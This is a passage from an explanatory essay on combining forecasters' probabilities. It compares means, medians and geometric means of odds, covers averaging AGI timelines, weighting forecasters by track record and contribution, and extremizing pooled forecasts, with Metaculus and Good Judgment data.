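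*Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that log odds are unbounded, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. Because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, one person among a hundred can move the mean probability by at most a percentage point.

The same post shows that pooled answers to related questions may not add up. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. One expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds is about 32.5% for each event, so the total is about 97%. The median is 25% for each, for a total of 75%, and Metaculus warns that the medians in its groups of questions need not sum to 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, so the total is 100%. An analyst can rescale the probabilities to total 100%, as in the example of the beds, but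 then the probability of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. Similarly, adding up the pooled risks from separate causes may not give the pooled total risk.

The arithmetic mean is right when one of several equally credible models is correct and nobody knows which. If each of the five answers comes from a different theory of the danger, and one of those theories is true, the probability is the average of the answers, or 11.3%. People deciding whether to pay for protection should use that figure, since there is a one in five chance that they face a 50% risk.

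Human forecasters rarely fit this case exactly. Someone who has weighed several theories before answering 1% has already done some averaging, and two such people probably share much of their evidence. The argument for using the mean is stronger the more each answer reflects a single theory held with total confidence.

### Scores on Metaculus questions

Metaculus has enough resolved questions to compare the rules directly. The first two columns of scores cover 847 yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The third covers 330 newer questions. All are Brier scores, so lower is better.

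| Rule | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts weigh more | Newer questions, recent forecasts weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.090 |

The geometric mean of odds came first each time, but it beat the median by only 0.001 on the newer questions. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice the largest gap between rules. Handling stale forecasts is therefore a better first use of limited time than choosing the formula.

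The geometric mean of odds may have won partly because Metaculus forecasts were underconfident for years, and it usually gives more extreme probabilities than the arithmetic mean. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of well-calibrated forecasts that differ is always underconfident, and argue that the median tends to be too. When the crowd is underconfident, a rule that gives more extreme probabilities will score well whether or not it treats the evidence correctly. The geometric mean's lead shrank on newer questions, when the crowd had become better calibrated.

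The scores are even less informative about tiny risks, because the comparison rounded forecasts to whole percentages between 1% and 99%. An extreme forecast such as 0.01% therefore could not distort the result. Within that range, the rules often give similar answers, unlike in the example with five people. For a risk that most people put below 1%, the choice of rule has to depend on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. If they are known to have thought hard, the geometric mean of odds is a good default. In an open poll where some people type zeros, the median is safer.

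### Pooling dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over years, so there are two ways to average several timelines. Suppose Fay and Gil both give bell curves for when AGI will arrive. Fay's is centered around 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, and Gil's around 2060, with a standard deviation of ten. Each curve has about two thirds of its probability within one standard deviation of its center.

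The first method averages cumulative probabilities, year by year. It takes the chance that each person gives to AGI by a certain year, F₁ and F₂, and averages them:

F(year) = (F₁(year) + F₂(year)) / 2

The second method averages quantiles, the years when each person's cumulative probability reaches a given level. Fay's probability reaches 10% in 2027 and Gil's in 2047, so the pooled probability reaches 10% in 2037. Fay's reaches 50% in 2030 and Gil's in 2060, so the pooled probability reaches 50% in 2045.

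| AGI by | Fay | Gil | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2035 | 99% | 0.6% | 50% | 5% |
| 2040 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 20% |
| 2050 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 80% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 99% |

Both methods give a mean of 2045, but averaging probabilities gives a median of 2035, ten years earlier than averaging quantiles. It also gives a much wider middle 80% range, 2028 to 2068, compared with 2037 to 2053 for averaging quantiles.

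The extra width comes from the disagreement. When analysts average probabilities, the variance of the combined forecast (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the centers. For Fay and Gil that is 52 + 225 = 277, a standard deviation of about 17 years. Averaging the quantiles of bell curves averages their standard deviations, which gives six years because the 30-year gap between the two centers is left out. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that the quantile average of bell curves is always another bell curve, while averaging probabilities can produce several humps.

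Here it produces two humps, one around 2030 and the other around 2060. The humps would merge if both people had a standard deviation of 15 years or more. The median lies between the humps, where the cumulative probability rises only from 49% to 51% in the six years after 2034, so a small change in weights can move it a long way. If Fay counts for 48% of the pool instead of 50%, the median moves from 2035 to 2042.

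The quantile average has the opposite problem. It puts 60% of the probability between 2040 and 2050, though Fay gives that decade almost no chance and Gil gives it 14%. Howerton and colleagues, who study how to combine models of epidemics, say the choice should depend on how the disagreement is interpreted. Averaging probabilities treats the forecasts as alternative futures, any of which might come true. Averaging quantiles treats them as noisy estimates of one true distribution, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. If Fay thinks current methods will lead to AGI and Gil thinks a major discovery is missing, neither theory supports the compromise of 2045, so averaging the probabilities makes more sense.

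The evidence is mixed in areas where researchers can check forecasts against outcomes. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, report that averaging quantiles did better in surveys of professional macroeconomic forecasters, while averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate across many studies of expert judgment. Neither method was consistently better for electricity prices. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods, with a setting chosen from past data. No such data exist for the arrival of AGI, so people forecasting it have to rely on the kind of reasoning that Howerton and colleagues recommend.

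Quantile averaging also has a practical drawback for AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median year to average. Averaging probabilities still works, because that person has a probability of AGI arriving by each year, even though it never exceeds 40%. Grace's team uses this method for its surveys of AI researchers, which is one reason the combined curves are so wide.

Taking medians instead of means avoids the choice, because the median curve is the same whether one takes it year by year or quantile by quantile. But a median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If a third forecaster, Hal, expects AGI around 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, the median curve is Hal's from now on, and moving Gil's center from 2060 to 2100 would not change it.

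After pooling the distributions, we still have to choose which number to publish. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a 2022 question about how many monkeypox infections there would be that year. The Community Prediction was about 248,000, the median of the pooled distribution. The same distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections, and its mean was about 1.7 million, seven times the median. A planner who needed the expected number of infections would have greatly underestimated it by using the median. For dates, the median is usually the better number to publish, since a small chance of AGI arriving centuries from now can make the mean much later, and any chance that it never arrives leaves the mean undefined.

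## Weighting forecasters by track record

The pooling rules in the previous section count each person equally, but all of them also work with weights. A weighted mean multiplies each probability by that person's share and adds the results, and a weighted geometric mean of odds does the same with log-odds. If Ana has a better record than Carl, an analyst can give her a larger share. Deciding how much larger is hard because past scores are partly luck.

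### From scores to weights

A careful analyst sets track-record weights in five steps:

1. Score everyone's forecasts on resolved questions, for example with the Brier score.
2. Correct for difficulty, as the Good Judgment studies did, by comparing each score with the average for everyone who answered the same question. The Peer score on Metaculus also works this way.
3. Shrink short records towards the average, because ten good answers may be luck.
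4. Turn the results into weights that add up to 100%.
5. Test the weights on questions that played no part in setting them.

One formula can handle both the correction and the shrinking:

expected score = B − (A − s) × n / (n + k)

Here s is a person's average Brier score on n resolved questions, A is everyone's average on those same questions, and B is the average over all people and questions. The constant k sets how quickly to trust a record. With k = 50, a person's lead over the average counts for half its size after 50 questions and 80% after 200. Each person's weight is 1 / (expected score), divided by the sum of 1 / (expected score) over all forecasters.

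Take three forecasters, with B = 0.20 and k = 50.

| | Iris | Jack | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Own Brier score | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Everyone's average on those questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Lead over the average | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Lead after shrinking | 0.048 | 0.017 | −0.020 |
| Expected score | 0.152 | 0.183 | 0.220 |
| Weight | 40% | 33% | 27% |

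If the analyst had used 1 / s without the correction or the shrinking, Jack would have 57% of the weight based on ten fairly easy questions. Suppose Iris now gives an event 10%, Jack 40% and Kim 25%. The pooled forecast is 25% with equal weights, 24% with the weights in the table, and 30% with the 1 / s weights. Good weights often give nearly the same forecast as equal weights, but bad ones can shift it a lot.

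The weights in the table are also mild. Raising 1 / (expected score) to the fourth power would give Iris 59% and Kim 13%, and the pooled forecast would be 20%. An analyst has to choose both the power and k from past data, so these choices need testing too. A common test leaves out one resolved question, sets the weights from all the others, forecasts the missing question and repeats this for every question. This slightly overstates accuracy, because the weights for a question from 2011 depend partly on what people did in 2013. A stricter test sets the weights using only questions that had resolved by the time of each forecast.

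### How many resolved questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.02. That is a large gap, more than twice the largest difference between pooling rules on Metaculus. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15 / √n. A difference of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so

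n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

The average participant in the Good Judgment study of 743 forecasters attempted 121 questions in two years, so answering 216 would take about three and a half years. Even then the test would succeed only half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. An 80% chance of success requires about 440 questions, and more if some of them concern the same election or AI model, because forecasts on related questions tend to be right or wrong together.

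Weights can be useful long before the difference between forecasters is statistically significant. In this example, the better forecaster is ahead 72% of the time after 20 questions and 91% of the time after 100. Shrinking weights this evidence by its strength. If people's true skill has a standard deviation of 0.02, and their lead over the average varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best value for k is 0.15² / 0.02², or about 56.

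Picking the best forecaster from a large group is much riskier than comparing two people. If 100 equally good forecasters each answer 20 questions, the luckiest will beat the average by about 0.08. An analyst who keeps only the leader would be acting on luck four times as large as the real gap between our two forecasters.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have known for decades that simple averages of forecasts tend to beat averages with carefully estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces this finding's name, the "forecast combination puzzle", to James Stock and Mark Watson, who used it in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

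A small example explains much of why estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights. Lena and Max forecast the same quantity, and their errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weight for Lena is 1.2 / 2.2, or 54.5%, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% worse. The extra variance from a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from the best one, so an estimated weight beats equal weights only if it falls between 50% and 59%.

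With 20 past forecasts from each person, the estimated weight is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and the combined variance rises to about 0.57 on average. The analyst would need about 120 past forecasts to do as well as equal weights. *Forecast combinations* describes the same explanation, that estimating the weights adds more error than the best weights could remove. Equal weights are optimal when all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair's errors are equally correlated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a related result for probability distributions and calls equal performance a plausible default for someone unsure which forecaster is better.

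The best weights may also change over time. If all the forecasts come from flawed models and conditions shift, weights fitted to the old conditions can do worse than not weighting at all. Weighting AI forecasters by track record has a similar problem if the record covers years of slower progress.

Unequal weights may still be useful even when they fail to beat equal weights in a test, though. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish two combinations of the same forecasts, because variation in the forecasts themselves has a much larger effect than the weights do.

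Most of this research combines a few economic models of similar accuracy, while a forecasting website mixes superforecasters with people like Carl. If Max's error variance were 3 instead of 1.2, equal weights would give a combined variance of 1, and the best weights 0.75. Weights estimated from only 20 forecasts would still give about 0.78. Track-record weights are therefore most promising for open crowds with large differences in skill, and least promising for panels already selected for accuracy.

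### Weights in the Good Judgment tournament

The Good Judgment data fit that pattern. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper that Atanasov also led, compared prediction markets with polls in which people state probabilities. Market prices beat the simple mean of the polls. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the pooled probability to fit past outcomes. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. But the researchers applied the three adjustments together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the weights contributed.

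Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, tested the adjustments separately and in every combination, on yes-or-no questions from all four years. They left out one question at a time, as described above. Their weights follow a simple formula:

weight ∝ (accuracy)^a × (updating)^b

Accuracy is 1 minus a person's average Brier score on the other questions. People with no record get 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always answers 50%. Updating is the number of times the person revised their forecast on this question, scaled between 0 and 1. The data determine a and b, which also lie between 0 and 1.

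Under this formula, even a perfect forecaster gets at most a third more weight than a newcomer who updates equally often, since 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. But someone who has updated a forecast ten times can get ten times the weight of someone who has updated it once. The weights can therefore depend much more on effort on the question than on past accuracy.

Weighting people and discounting old forecasts each improved on the plain average by reducing bias and making better use of what different people knew. Recalibration alone did at least as well as any combination that included weights. For superforecasters, plain averaging matched the methods trained on past outcomes, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among superforecasters is noise, which averaging already removes.

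Later geopolitical forecasting projects have still used weights. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a system that gave more weight to people with good records, to frequent small revisions, and to longer written explanations with more sources and numbers. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which a statistical model estimated each forecast's chance of being right. Weighting forecasts by those estimates beat a simpler pool that weighted people by their confidence.

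### Crediting people for what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that a person's own score is the wrong basis for a weight. Forecasters read the same news, so they tend to do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions. Budescu and Chen instead measure each person's contribution, which is how much better the crowd's average scores with that person than without:

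contribution = average over questions of (crowd's score − crowd's score without the person)

In this formula, a higher score is better. Forecasters whose contribution is zero or less get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions.

For example, the average of Ana, Ben and Carl's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.153. The score would be 0.192 without Ana, 0.172 without Ben and 0.115 without Carl. Their contributions are therefore 0.039, 0.019 and −0.038, and their weights are 67%, 33% and zero.

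Budescu and Chen tested the method on Forecasting ACE, a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events between July 2010 and January 2012. The volunteers were mostly casual. They answered about ten questions on average, only 420 answered at least ten, and 90% did not revise their first answers. The table gives the scores converted to the ordinary Brier scale.

| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
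| Mean of all 1,233 people | 0.164 |
| Mean of the 420 with at least ten answers | 0.163 |
| The 420, weighted by past scores | 0.227 |
| The 220 with the best past scores, weighted by those scores | 0.199 |
| The 220 people with positive contributions, equal weights | 0.135 |
| The same 220, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

Leaving out the 813 people who had answered fewer than ten questions made almost no difference, so the number of answers was a poor way to choose whom to include. Weighting by past score did much worse than not weighting. Weighting by contribution cut the error by 28%, and about 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to include.

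In a stricter test, Budescu and Chen combined forecasts of 90 new events, using weights based only on events that had already resolved. The weighted forecast beat the plain mean on 71 of them. They report a 39% improvement, but the average scores, 83.56 out of 100 for the mean and 87.90 for the weighted forecast, imply that weighting closed only about 26% of the gap to a perfect score. On economic questions, the weighted forecast did worse than the mean.

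Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, repeated the comparison on Good Judgment data from 2012 to 2014, using people who had answered at least 20 questions. Contribution weights beat equal weights in all eight groups, by 48 to 64% in the first year and 10 to 38% in the second. Weights based on past scores also beat equal weights in seven of the groups, so they may have failed on Forecasting ACE partly because its records were short. The second-year gains were only 10 and 11% for teams, compared with 29 and 38% for people working alone, because teammates share what they know, which leaves less for weights to add.

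### Small crowds and test questions

The simplest kind of weighting is to select a few people and average their forecasts equally. The psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed this in 2014 under the name "select crowds". They used simulations and 90 existing data sets to show that the average of about five people with good records is very accurate in a wide range of settings. However, these small groups had only a small advantage over the whole crowd, and the researchers measured accuracy by average absolute error, which, unlike the Brier score, does not reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities.

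Budescu and Chen found something similar in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation between 1999 and 2011, a pool of the six people with the highest contributions scored 62.6 out of 100, against 57.9 for the plain mean. Pools of fewer than three people did worse than the mean. However, the choice of six came from looking at the results, so an analyst in 1999 could not have known to use that number. For economic growth, every pool did worse than giving all outcomes equal probability, and weighting cannot make up for knowledge that every forecaster lacks.

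For experts who have never made forecasts, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that replaces the track record with a test. Each expert answers questions whose answers are known to whoever runs the test but not to the expert. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall between the lowest and highest values about nine times in ten.

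Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected pattern this badly or worse. For example, an expert might give a median and a range for each of ten test questions. If the truth always falls inside the range, five times on each side of the median, the score is about 0.55. If it falls outside four times, twice at each end, and splits evenly within the range otherwise, the score is about 0.10. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight, so the method rewards narrow ranges only from people whose ranges usually contain the truth.

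Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons in which Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert. They also note that the weights vary with the choice of test and scoring rule, tend to favor a few people too heavily, and work badly if the test questions have little to do with the real ones. For a panel of AI researchers, the method has the practical advantage that a test can be done in an afternoon, while a track record takes years to build.

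### The best forecasters on Metaculus

A Metaculus employee, who disclosed the conflict of interest, tested select crowds on the site's data. For each yes-or-no question, the employee ranked users by their reputation when the question opened and pooled the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. Each pool was compared with a pool of everyone else and with the full Community Prediction, all using the same recency-weighted median. The employee also tested pools that left out the worst 5 to 30 users and pools of users drawn at random. The data included 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, of which 175 had at least 200 and 27 had at least 600.

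| Pool | Average result |
|---|---|
| Best 5 | Worse than everyone else pooled |
| Best 10 | Better than everyone else on questions with few forecasters, worse on questions with many |
| Best 30 | Better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters |
| Best 5 to 30, against the whole crowd | Almost always worse, and never clearly better |
| Whole crowd without the worst 5 to 30 | Slightly worse than the whole crowd |
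| Random users, same number as the best | Much worse than the best |

The best users had skill, since they beat random groups of the same size, but there were too few of them to beat a large crowd. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, the pool of everyone else did better on average than the best users, regardless of how many of the best users it was compared with. The whole crowd did better still, so including the best users improved the combined forecast.

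A small group is also at a disadvantage, regardless of skill, because its forecasts are more likely to go out of date. The experiment scored forecasts over the whole time a question was open, and 200 people will usually include someone who has read today's news, while ten may not. The ten might have beaten the crowd on the afternoon they made their forecasts and then fallen behind over the following year.

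More surprisingly, removing the worst forecasters didn't help. This may be because newcomers start with a reputation of −0.5, which then rises or falls with the points they earn relative to other users, so filtering out low reputations may mostly remove new people instead of bad forecasters. A median also limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, so there is little to gain from removing them.

All of these results depend on that one reputation score, which reflects how much people take part as well as how accurate they are. Ranking people by average Brier score might pick a different 30. The experiment also used only medians and pooled all subjects together, although someone with an excellent record on elections may know little about semiconductors.

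Most importantly, the best forecasters were unpaid volunteers who had answered the question in their spare time, some perhaps in a minute, and nobody asked them to do anything differently. A real project would choose people, pay them, hold them responsible for their answers and let them argue with one another, and any of these could make them more accurate. The experiment tests whether good volunteers' existing forecasts can replace a crowd's, not whether good forecasters are worth hiring.

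### The end of the Metaculus Prediction

The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by past accuracy and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1 (extremizing), beat the other pools in most of these comparisons. Its success suggests that giving weaker forecasters a small weight works better than giving them none. But the experiment did not separate the effect of the weights from that of extremizing.

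In March 2023 the Metaculus Prediction's average Brier score across all questions was 0.120, slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.126. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports scores of 0.107 and 0.108, respectively. The gap was wider on AI questions, though there were few of them. One user who compared the site's pooling rules noted that the Metaculus Prediction had begun to underperform on more recent questions.

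Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, the same year it rewrote its website and made the code public. The entry in the site's guide gives no reason and names no weighted successor. Old values are still available in the Aggregation Explorer tool. My guess is that an edge of 0.001 may not have justified maintaining a complicated model through the rewrite.

Metaculus measures forecasters' accuracy through Peer scores and leaderboards but does not use these measures in its Community Prediction for the date of AGI, so anyone who wants a version weighted by track record has to build it.

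### A few paid experts or many volunteers

Suppose an organization has $2,000 to forecast an AI question. It could pay five excellent forecasters for two hours each at $200 an hour, or it could run a small prize contest that attracts 200 volunteers. If people's individual errors are unrelated, the expected Brier score of an average of N people is

shared error + individual error / N

Shared error is the error that everyone in the group makes together, plus the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. Suppose shared error is 0.12 for the volunteers and 0.10 for the experts, and individual error is 0.10 for a volunteer and 0.04 for an expert. The 200 volunteers then score 0.1205 and the five experts score 0.108. One expert alone would score 0.14, which is worse than the volunteers, and two would score about the same as the volunteers.

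Adding more volunteers would hardly help, because even a million would score 0.12. If the experts' shared error were also 0.12, five experts would score 0.128 and the volunteers would do better. The choice depends more on whether the experts know something the volunteers don't than on each expert's individual accuracy.

The tournament evidence favors small, skilled groups. In the Good Judgment data, Satopää and colleagues found that enlarging a crowd of untrained people from 5 to 75 improved their average forecast only a little. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared small crowds of elite forecasters with larger ordinary ones, and the elite crowds were more accurate in both markets and polls. But Good Judgment had found those elite forecasters by scoring thousands of people for at least a year, and an organization starting from nothing would have to do its own search.

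Chen and colleagues estimated how cheap the search could be. Everyone answers a share p of the questions as practice, the organizer keeps a share w of the people, and only they answer the rest. The cost, as a fraction of having everyone answer everything, is

p + (1 − p) × w

If 30% of the questions are practice and the organizer then keeps 20% of the people, the cost is 44% of what it would be if everyone answered every question. In one study's data, 25 practice questions were enough to choose 20 top contributors from about 100 trained volunteers. This saved 57% of the cost, and the 20 had a Brier score of 0.047 on later questions (lower is better). Keeping 15 people at random after 40 practice questions saved 46%, with a score of 0.060.

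The organizer also has to decide how long to pay forecasters. Across all subjects on Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every pooling rule. The gain was at least twice the Metaculus Prediction's average edge over the Community Prediction, which was about 0.006. For a question that will stay open for ten years, paying 20 good forecasters to update their forecasts every few months is probably better than paying the best five for a single afternoon.

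## Extremizing the pooled forecast

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool, whatever the weights. The best forecast may lie outside that range. Analysts can sometimes get closer to it by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

Two people estimate the chance that a coin's next flip will land heads. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely, so both start at 50%. Each then sees one flip land heads and correctly moves to 2/3. If they saw different flips, someone who knew about both should say 3/4. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3, which is too close to 50%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses this example to show why moving an average further from the starting point can improve it.

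Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two people who each see a flip land heads put a 2/3 chance on the two-headed coin. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, because the second forecast adds nothing, and rise to 4/5 if they saw different ones. An analyst who receives only the two numbers can't tell these cases apart.

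### The formula

The most common way to extremize a pooled probability p uses a single exponent, a:

extremized p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A higher one pushes it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, and a lower one pulls it towards 50%. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The geometric mean of odds for the five risk estimates in the section on pooling rules was 1.9% (1 in 53), and the same exponent reduces it to about 0.04% (1 in 2,700).

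The formula raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power a, which multiplies the log-odds by a. In the coin example, moving from 2/3 to 3/4 increases the odds from 2 to 3, which takes an exponent of about 1.6. Moving from 2/3 to 4/5 increases them from 2 to 4, which takes an exponent of 2.

If n people start from 50% and their evidence is fully independent, their combined log-odds are the sum of their individual log-odds. That sum is n times the average, so the right exponent for the geometric mean of odds is n. For the five risk estimates, an exponent of 5 would give a risk of about 1 in 370 million, even though one of the five people said 50%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so analysts use far smaller exponents.

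### Two reasons why averages are too timid

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why extremizing had improved the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. They first suspected random error near the ends of the probability scale. If the best possible forecast is 95%, a forecaster can be too high by at most five points but too low by as many as 95. For example, if three people forecast 99.3%, 95% and 72%, the highest and lowest forecasts are equally far from 95% in log-odds. The mean of the three is 89%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds both give 95%.

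Extremizing also improved the median, so this can't be the whole explanation. The second reason is that sensible forecasters hold back when they know they are missing information. Someone whose own evidence points to 80% may say 67%, because the evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This caution is correct for an individual and can make them well calibrated, but if other people hold the missing evidence, the group has less reason for caution than any of its members.

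In Baron and colleagues' model, each forecaster cautiously multiplies their log-odds by a fraction c, and raising the odds to the power 1/c undoes this. For example, a forecaster who moves from 80% to 67% has halved their log-odds, so the exponent is 2. The median needs correcting only for this caution, but the mean also needs correcting for random error. In a simulation with 100 true probabilities between 50% and 99.5%, one well-chosen exponent corrected for both effects to within half a percentage point.

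### Exponents on Good Judgment questions

Baron and colleagues then looked for the best exponents on 80 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first year. They split forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half, based on how the forecasters had rated their own expertise on each question.

| Pool | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
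| More expert half, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 89% |
| More expert half, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 82% |
| Less expert half, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 93% |
| Less expert half, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 88% |

Extremizing cut the error by 9% to 29%, and it helped the less expert half most. The more expert half scored better before extremizing, but the less expert half scored slightly better afterwards, whether the researchers used means or medians. People who think they know little about a question may still know a good deal as a group, but a plain average understates this because each of them forecasts cautiously.

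These gains are probably overstated. The researchers measured the improvement on the same questions they used to choose each exponent. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing hurts accuracy most on such questions, so leaving one out tends to raise the best-fitting exponent.

The exponents are also less certain than they look. When the researchers refitted them, leaving out one question at a time, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.09. But leaving out one of more than 80 questions hardly changes the data. The usual correction multiplies this spread by about nine, which gives standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The gap between the two halves could therefore be partly due to chance.

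Other work on the tournament also supports extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, averaged log-odds and multiplied the result by a fitted exponent. This method beat several common pooling rules on 69 geopolitical events with more than 1,300 forecasters. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that extremizing has performed well, but objects that the exponent gives analysts another number to choose. An analyst who chooses it after seeing the outcomes can make almost any pool look good.

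### How much forecasters share

The best exponent depends on how much of their information forecasters have in common. In the information-diversity model of Satopää and colleagues, the evidence is a large pool of small pieces, some for the event and some against it, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces, adds them up and reports the chance that the total for the whole pool is positive. The best exponent in this model depends on how much of the pool each forecaster sees and how much of that the others also see.

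Suppose two people each see 30% of the evidence and both say 70%. In this model, the right pooled forecast depends on the overlap:

- If they saw entirely different evidence, it is 92%.
- If half of what each person saw was the same, it is 77%.
- If they saw exactly the same evidence, it is 70%.

The amount of evidence also matters. If the two had each seen only 10% of the pool, with no overlap, the answer would be 87% instead of 92%.

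Satopää and colleagues prove that, unless all forecasters have the same information, pushing the pooled forecast slightly towards the extremes is more likely to improve it than to harm it. Their proof applies to an average on a scale very similar to log-odds, and only to small pushes. On a particular question, the ideal correction can be any size and can even be towards 50%.

The model can estimate how much forecasters' information overlaps from their forecasts on a single question, because people with the same information tend to give similar numbers. It needs no resolved questions, which makes it useful for forecasts about AI. Satopää and colleagues tested it on forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 events from the tournament's second year. The mean scored 0.132, the average of the log-odds 0.128 and the model 0.123. But the model also assumes that forecasters are well calibrated and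 start from 50%, whereas only 23 of the 123 events happened.

### Extremizing and effort

Extremizing helped superforecasters much less than it helped the first-year volunteers, partly because superforecasters put in more effort. Members of superforecaster teams shared what they read, so each forecast already reflected most of what the others knew. Satopää and colleagues report that such a team's average forecast often needs little or no extremizing.

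Forecasts from people who rated themselves as more expert also needed less extremizing. In the model, better-informed people's forecasts need more extremizing if the overlap in their information stays the same, but that overlap usually grows as people learn more about a subject. Two people who each know 90% of what there is to know must have at least 80% of it in common, while two people who each know 10% may have nothing in common.

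A mixed pool therefore has no single right exponent. Suppose a close-knit team averages 80% and a group of volunteers who work alone averages 70%. Averaging the two groups' log-odds with equal weight gives a pooled forecast of 75%, and an exponent of 2 raises it to 90%. But that treats the team's members as if they had independent information. If the analyst extremizes only the volunteers' forecast, it rises to 84%, and the pooled forecast is 82%. Extremizing each group separately before combining them takes more work, but it avoids counting the team's shared information several times.

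However, casual forecasters don't always need a large exponent. If 200 visitors to a website have read the same headline, they have one piece of evidence among them. Someone who copies the number already on the page adds no evidence. The volunteers in the tournament's first year knew that the project would combine their forecasts, and many worked alone, so their exponents may be too large for a public site that shows everyone the crowd's answer.

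Extremizing also offsets some of the error from careless 50% answers like Carl's. With an exponent of 2, the Brier score for the average of Ana, Ben and Carl improves from 0.153 to 0.090, although extremizing was bound to help here because the average was on the right side of 50% for all three events. Part of the gain from extremizing an open crowd's forecast may come from offsetting careless answers. Giving Carl less weight would address the problem more directly, and an analyst who has already done so should use a smaller exponent.

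### The starting point

The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. That is right for the coin, where both people start at 50%, but most questions have a different starting point, called the prior. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and pooling their evidence should raise the probability above 30%. The formula lowers it instead, because 30% is below 50%.

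Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain the problem as double counting. Every forecaster has already taken the base rate into account. If two of them have separate evidence, their average includes the base rate twice, when it should count once. Extremizing removes the extra copy, so it must move the forecast away from the base rate:

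new log-odds = base log-odds + a × (pooled log-odds − base log-odds)

When the base rate is 50%, the base log-odds are zero and the formula reduces to the usual one. The table shows the effect of a = 2 on two pooled forecasts.

| Base rate | 30% becomes | 1.9% becomes |
|---|---|---|
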